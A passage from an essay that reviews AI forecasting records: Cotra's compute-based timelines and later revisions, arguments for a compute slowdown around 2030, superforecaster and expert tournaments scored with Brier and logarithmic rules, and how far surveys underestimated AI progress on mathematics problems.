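The later figure is uncertain too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares pairs of models directly and gets results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable. Still, all of these estimates are higher than 30%.

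A simplified example shows how far this one parameter moves the date. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020's algorithms, which is $10^{12}$ times what GPT-3 took. Let physical compute grow 3.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. With algorithmic progress of 30%, effective compute grows $3.6 \times 1.3 = 4.7$-fold a year, and with 200% it grows $3.6 \times 3 = 10.8$-fold. Counting from the start of 2020, the waiting times are

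$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 4.7} \approx 18 \text{ years} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.8} \approx 12 \text{ years.}$$

Now suppose that spending stops growing in 2030, so that physical compute grows only as fast as chips improve, say 40% a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Compute keeps growing 3.6-fold | Compute growth drops to 40% a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 2037 | 2050 |
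| 200% a year | 2031 | 2032 |

The end of the spending boom delays reaching the target by 13 years if algorithmic progress is slow, but by about one year if it is fast, because AI has then nearly reached the target by 2030. Cotra also expected spending to grow much more slowly after a while, so a mistake about algorithms could add decades to her date.

### Davidson's revision and its report card

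In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a more detailed version of the model. It allowed for AI that automates part of the economy, including part of AI research, before it can do everything. This makes the forecast date earlier, because partly capable AI attracts investment and helps with the research. Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's.

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox replaced Davidson's assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, while the interactive version of Davidson's model assumed 2.5-fold. That change alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also raised the estimated share of AI research and development tasks that AI could already do to about 2.5%. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. He then let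 growth in compute slow down, because he thought companies were unlikely to spend close to $1 trillion each unless AI seemed very near to full automation. He settled on an average date of 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035.

The 2.5% figure is much less certain than the growth rates, as Crox admitted. It moves the date by about as much as the measured change does.

Cotra's original median of 2050 is still 26 years away, so events have not refuted it, though she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Because she had published every parameter separately, critics could find the main fault within six years and say how large it was. Lunt also predicted 2050, but his forecast contains little that critics could correct.

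Some readers of the retrospective thought this too generous. One suspected that social pressure had fixed the respectable-sounding answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to reach it if she had used a better figure for algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander replied that she had little freedom over this parameter because there was hardly any other research on it. The reader answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, a sensible version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date. Publishing the parts of a forecast lets other people rerun the model with their own numbers, but it does not remove this kind of bias.

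### A slowdown around 2030

Cotra's model estimated when transformative AI would arrive, and other forecasters have used the same inputs to estimate when progress will slow. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* in March 2025 that companies could keep increasing investment and research staff exponentially for only a few more years, and that bottlenecks would start to appear around 2030. "Simplifying a bit", he wrote, either AI would reach AGI by about then or its progress would slow significantly.

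Todd's forecast of either AGI or slower progress is harder to refute than a forecast of just one of them, but it would be wrong if AI were still improving at today's rate in 2033 and nobody would call it AGI.

A 2024 Epoch AI study of four possible bottlenecks (power, chips, data, and delays in moving information around a very large computer) found that fourfold yearly growth in computing power was probably feasible until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of that year will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

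Companies have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and a company that trains for a year risks finishing with an outdated model. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027, unless companies compensate by using more chips.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* made a more specific case. The larger the investment, the longer a company has to wait before it can use what it has paid for:

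| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

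Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will probably fund one stage, see what it earns, and then decide about the next, so longer waits delay every stage. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would have brought it to $1 trillion around 2030. Including the longer waits moved that date to 2035.

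Epoch AI listed several objections to its own argument. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors predict a model's earnings before deployment.

The post *Slowdown After 2028* makes the strongest claim, that funding can't sustain the current growth in computing power beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it argues, another increase as large as this decade's would take until about 2050.

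### Compute, spending and power in late 2026

So far, growth in spending on compute has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Both rates exceed the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI had expected to slow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

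The companies that build the data centres are also spending more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta totalled more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole of 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Professional forecasters have underestimated this spending, just as many forecasters of AI have underestimated its progress. The research firm Dell'Oro now expects worldwide spending on data centres to pass $1 trillion in 2026. A year earlier, it had expected this in 2029 (Network World, *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure*, 2026).

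Electrical power has not stopped the growth either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than before. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, so the extra ten gigawatts would cost nearly $400 billion.

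The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown steadily since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. It grew sixfold in 2023, but that was because buyers rushed to get chips after ChatGPT came out, so the slower growth since then is little evidence of limits. Computing power also understates the recent gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

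Outsiders can no longer track the trend that matters most to the argument, growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is still xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run by now should be nearly ten times bigger. A run of that size may well have taken place, but the leading companies rarely publish such figures.

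The signs of strain are mostly in the companies' cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest builders would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. Amazon reported a cash outflow of $7.6 billion for that quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* linked October's fall in technology shares to fears of a bubble. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, a small example of the delays Epoch AI described. Bank of America expects the largest builders to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

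They will have to borrow the difference, and lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Most lenders wanted a guarantee from Google or the chip company Broadcom. Those who lent without one, and would be repaid last, charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

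Analysts do expect spending to level off. The table below shows their average forecast, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column gives a rough estimate of how fast new computing power would grow if companies spent a constant share of this money on chips and the chips' performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the current trend.

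| Year | Capital spending | Growth in the computing power bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 2.6-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.8-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6-fold |

The slowdown begins in 2027 on these figures and is obvious by 2028. Analysts' long-range forecasts often flatten out because analysts are reluctant to guess, and Dell'Oro's inaccurate forecast suggests treating these with caution. Amazon has already said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

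The leading AI companies could delay the effect on themselves by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of them at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI is already accelerating the whole economy.

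The slowdown is therefore not visible yet, and under most versions of the argument it wouldn't start before 2028. It would also be gradual. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, because even flat spending adds chips every year, and each generation is better than the last. Scott Alexander guessed in the comments on the retrospective that a collapse in investment would delay progress by only a year or two, since a rich company like Google would buy the half-built data centres. Another reader replied that nobody would then build the next chip factories, so the supply of new compute would stop growing. They could both be right, because the data centres would be bought quickly, while the lack of new factories would affect supply only after some years.

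Todd looked back at his essay in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He wrote that the methods he had expected to keep working until 2028 were all still working, and that his figures for what AI would be able to do had mostly been right or too low. That supports his account of what drives progress, but his claim about a slowdown remains untested.

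### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

The main reply to the input-limits argument is that AI could take over AI research. Millions of AI systems doing this work might improve algorithms so fast that effective compute kept growing even if physical compute hardly grew. People call the extreme version a software-only singularity.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if this reply is wrong. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves through experiments, which take compute $E$:

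$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The positive number $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas get to find as $A$ rises, and $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments helps. The formula includes neither human nor AI researchers. Eventually, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$, so algorithms improve quickly only while compute grows quickly. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates, their growth rates must be proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

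They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider the result decisive.

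*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the link between algorithms and compute. It estimates how much compute each past innovation saved and finds that the largest savings appear only at large scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. In very small training runs, a decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. If that pattern continues, slower growth in compute will also make new algorithms less valuable. The date of 2032 in the earlier example was based on algorithms continuing to improve by 200% a year after 2030. If their progress slows in proportion to compute, the date becomes 2036.

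Progress since then has fit the proportional rule less well. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year. Something besides the quantity of compute has therefore contributed to the time horizon's growth. It could be AI's own help with research, but it could also be a one-time gain from training models to reason, or a larger share of compute going into training.

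In economics, the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. Suppose AI multiplies the research workforce by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, research hardly speeds up, because the new researchers spend their time waiting for experiments. If $\sigma$ is 1 and both inputs matter equally, research goes $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as fast. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the speed-up is larger.

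*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated $\sigma$ from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two reasonable models. In the baseline model, researchers and compute replace each other easily. The other model accounts for experiments that have to be about as large as the latest frontier models, and its estimate of $\sigma$ is near zero, which means that researchers can hardly make up for a lack of compute. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

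More recent theory has not settled this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI and compute for training as separate reasons why AI self-improvement might slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments prevents an intelligence explosion.

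The two views should come apart once compute slows. Suppose that by 2030 growth in compute at the leading companies has dropped from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, and take today's other rates as the starting point:

| In 2030, with compute growing 1.5-fold a year | If compute is the bottleneck | If AI research replaces compute |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithmic efficiency | About 1.4-fold a year | About 8-fold a year or more |
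| Doubling time of the time horizon | About a year | 3.6 months or less |

The figures for the bottleneck view come from applying Whitfill and colleagues' rule of proportional growth to today's threefold improvement in algorithms. The eightfold figure is what would be needed to keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year. These predictions differ enough that even rough measurements could distinguish them.

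The comparison depends on growth in compute slowing. If AI revenue is high enough by 2028 to pay for another tenfold increase in compute, the forecast of a slowdown around 2030 will have failed, and it will still be unknown whether AI researchers could have sustained progress without that increase.

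## What superforecasters and researchers expected in tournaments and surveys

Lunt and Marcus chose what to predict, and forecasters who do that can pick easy questions. In a tournament, the organisers write the questions and scoring rules, and many people answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected AI forecasts this way since 2022, first in a tournament and later in a panel it surveys every month.

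### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the 80 had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The questions in those earlier contests were mainly about politics and economics over short periods, so nobody knew how well their skill would carry over to technology.

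*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages, and good explanations could win prizes. For questions that would have no answer for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

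By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
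| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on all four.

### What a 2.3% forecast costs

A scoring rule turns a comparison like this into a number. The two most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to the event, and let $o$ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Then

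$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if it happened} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Both are penalties, so lower is better. The unit of the logarithmic score is the nat. For the Olympiad question, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier, gold medal | Nats, gold medal | Brier, no gold medal | Nats, no gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
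| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| AI experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both rules are proper, so forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$ expects a Brier penalty of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the penalty is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. Forecasters who move their stated probability away from their belief, towards 50% to look cautious or towards zero to look confident, worsen their expected score.

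The rules differ in how they treat extreme confidence. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so a forecast of 0.1% for the gold medal would have scored 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' score. The logarithmic penalty for that forecast would have been 6.9 nats, nearly twice theirs, and for a forecast of zero it is infinite. The difference between two logarithmic penalties is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The superforecasters' penalty was 1.32 nats larger than the experts', and $e^{1.32}$ is 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3), so the medal is evidence of 3.7 to 1 for the experts' view over the superforecasters'. Neither group did well. Yudkowsky's 16% on nearly the same question would have received a smaller penalty, 1.83 nats.

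The superforecasters would need about 20 similar non-events to make up for this one medal. Most tournaments include plenty of non-events because organisers like to ask about dramatic events that rarely happen. A group that gives low probabilities to everything will therefore look good until one of those events occurs.

The ratios in the experts' favour on the four questions are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, but the combined evidence is weaker than their product, about 65 to 1, because the questions were not independent. The same advance in language models raised the scores on all of them, and two were about competition mathematics. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had given a 10% chance to language models improving very fast, and expected four particular results if they did and none of them otherwise. Each result then has a 10% chance, but the chance of all four is also 10%, not one in 10,000. If the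 four questions amounted to a single test, the combined ratio would be about 2.8 to 1, taking the geometric mean. The true figure is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and probably nearer the low end.

### The rest of the scorecard

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the superforecasters' 2.3% Olympiad forecast as a sign that the forecasting record favours people who expect fast progress over many of their critics. The tournament's AI results support him. But the Olympiad was the worst of the superforecasters' four AI forecasts, and over all 38 questions they were about as accurate as the experts. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

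Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about green energy, and their forecasts were closer to the outcomes. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while experts predicted 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting less progress than specialists did worked for green energy but not for AI, so that habit alone is little help in predicting which technology will disappoint next.

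The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was possibly enough to beat the no-change baseline but not the trend baseline.

The longer-range forecasts have not yet resolved. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' median was 2046. Advanced AI here means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. If such a system appears before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' interval. The superforecasters also gave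 a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but that is the median of only five forecasts.

These numbers depended on how the organisers asked. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, which is nearly the same claim. Hadshar concluded that the forecasters' views seemed inconsistent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use the four AI results to decide whose view of 2060 to trust.

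### LEAP, the monthly panel

In June 2025, the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. For most questions, participants give several percentiles, so the Institute can score their uncertainty as well as their best guess.

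The experts generally expected faster progress than the public and slightly faster progress than the superforecasters, but they expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts, and his own, with what had happened. The table combines his figures with the panel's.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
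|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 23% by the end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
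| 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' forecasts were most clearly too low for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems like those that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. AI performance has already passed the median forecasts of the other 77%, with four years to go.

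The panel's programming forecast looks even worse, but the measurement is cruder. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. A commenter pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems. Each problem moves the score by almost seven percentage points, so the exact size of the miss means little. But the panel expected two solved problems by the end of 2026, so it clearly underestimated the pace of progress, though not every member did, since a quarter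 of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

Most forecasters expected the time horizon to reach its actual level eight months later than it did. Todd's forecast of six hours, with a range of about five to nine, was closer. It may still turn out slightly low, because GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours if the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found still holds.

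For the question about work, the Institute showed the panel a baseline of 2% of working hours for November 2024. Forecasters who expected 4% by the end of 2025 therefore thought they were predicting a doubling. The economists who produced the baseline later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% that Todd gives is comparable with the revised baseline, the real increase was about 40%. The panel would then have underestimated the level and overestimated the growth rate, and comparing 4% with 5.7% shows only the first error.

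### Who came closest

By Todd's count, the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the AI experts did better but also underestimated it. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd thought only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

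That is generous to some of them, because Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 was off by more than a few months. Todd was also judging his own forecasts alongside others', on questions he had selected. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two greatly underestimated the pace of progress. He also suspects that his revenue forecast was too high. But the Institute also concluded that its median expert had underestimated progress on the programming test, and it has no obvious reason to make its own panel look slow.

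Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded an AI Digest survey that asked respondents to predict scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest underestimate was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Todd had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% a year after the date of the survey's 40% forecast, so better forecasts than the panel's were possible in 2025.

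Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's, the gain in ability that takes a model from 2% to 4% also takes it from 10% to about 18%, or from 40% to 58%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will therefore forecast far too low.

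Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Forecasts of slow progress were therefore right about the economy, but this does little to show which forecasters were more accurate, because nearly everyone gave this outcome a high probability.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Researchers who build AI made the largest error in this record. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences, as Katja Grace, who leads the work, explains in its *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions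 in the field, and people had solved only one.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before the date the researchers had forecast. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations for how fluids move, in 88 hours with thousands of AI agents working in parallel. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

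In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Noga Alon called "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians then interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* still expected AI to keep complementing human talent. In October, OpenAI released findings on 377 problems in one day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*.

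Credit for Navier-Stokes is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having any access to their work. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI, and there were so many results that year that it is hard to put them down to one lucky case. The 2054 date was far too late on any reasonable reading.

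LEAP's experts seem to have done much better than Todd, but mostly because their deadline was later. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. His log penalty would be 2.66 nats, against 0.51 for the median expert. If the median expert thought the breakthrough had the same chance of happening each year until it did, 60% by 2040 implies about 13% by the end of 2027 and 8% by the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the AI researchers' 50% by 2054 implies between 4% and 5% by the end of 2026.

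| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2026 | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | About 8% | 2.5 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | About 4.5% | 3.1 |

On what would happen in 2026, a forecast with a median of 2054 scores only a little worse than one giving a 60% chance by 2040, because both implied that the event was very unlikely that soon. The organisers could have measured this directly by asking for probabilities at several dates, including near ones.

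A few people expected it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". The forecast that Taylor graded gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was nine months too early. Its penalty was 0.92 nats, less than a third of the researchers' penalty, even though most people would call it wrong and couldn't say the same of a median date of 2054 until that year.

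The mathematics results, like the tournament's four AI questions, are not independent of each other. Most of them test whether a model that is good at hard problems with known answers can also solve problems that nobody has solved. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between these two abilities, but there was not, at least in a subject where a computer or a specialist can check the answer. Anyone who predicted slow progress because they expected a large gap should now expect a small one in similar fields. The results are much weaker evidence about writing, management or household robots.

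### A question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP also asked about overall AI progress, giving participants three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. The first version of the panel's white paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. People soon cited those figures in arguments about AGI. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, then noticed that the survey had not asked for those probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, explains the problem in detail.

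The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario best matched what had happened. That is a forecast of a vote, and it can differ a lot from a forecast of the world. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not, because some people always see things that way. Her average expectation for the vote is

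$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\%$$

Her 23% is not the best answer under either scoring rule. The panel used squared error, which rewards giving the average, so she should answer 35%. Under absolute error, she should answer 20%, the more likely result.

By the same calculation, an expert who had those expectations about the panel and answered 23% would herself give rapid progress just under a 5% chance. The published figure is therefore consistent with believing that rapid progress has about a one in four chance or about a one in twenty chance. Participants probably interpreted the question in different ways. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread their purpose.

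The Institute corrected the wording in its paper and defended the design. Ezra Karger, a coauthor, argued that a question about the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, while people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. He said it also separates a stubborn participant's own opinion from what the participant expects colleagues to conclude. Karger did not think the mistake had much effect on the report's five main findings, since each had other evidence behind it. titotal accepted this and agreed that some questions should be scorable, but he proposed asking for the plain probability first and then adding a question about the vote. That seems right, because a forecast of the vote can be scored and still not show a reader what experts believe.

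Bouchard separately objected that the slow scenario was itself very fast. In it, AI could do fairly standard tasks in homes and factories. Robots in some modern homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional human help. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under one in 1,000. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable household robot around the middle of 2032, and an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley thought a general-purpose one was about a decade away. Murphy and colleagues, however, described the same scenario as a plateau close to current levels, with few improvements.

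The wording offers a partial answer. Participants were asked which scenario would match best, so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. They could also enter any number for FrontierMath or AI's share of working hours, and the median forecasts there were well above the levels at the time. It is therefore hard to believe that most of the experts expected no progress.

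But the "best match" rule hides differences between forecasts. A participant who thinks AI has already peaked and one who expects dishwashing robots by 2030 both have to pick "slow". Their answers count toward the same percentage, so nobody can later tell how much of it meant stagnation. The label can also influence answers, since someone unsure what to expect may treat the middle option as the sensible one, whatever level of progress it describes.

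Each scenario also combined abilities that may not arrive together. If AI transforms mathematics by 2030 but still can't load a dishwasher, panellists will have to decide which matters more to choose a scenario, and forecasters have to guess what they will decide. A fourth option for progress slower than all three scenarios would have let Bouchard's view appear in the results. Separate questions about robots, research and writing would also have shown where the experts expected slow progress.

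## The claim that effects will be gradual: AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, possibly fast, but they expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades. The paper came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and the two forecasts have been rival reference points since.

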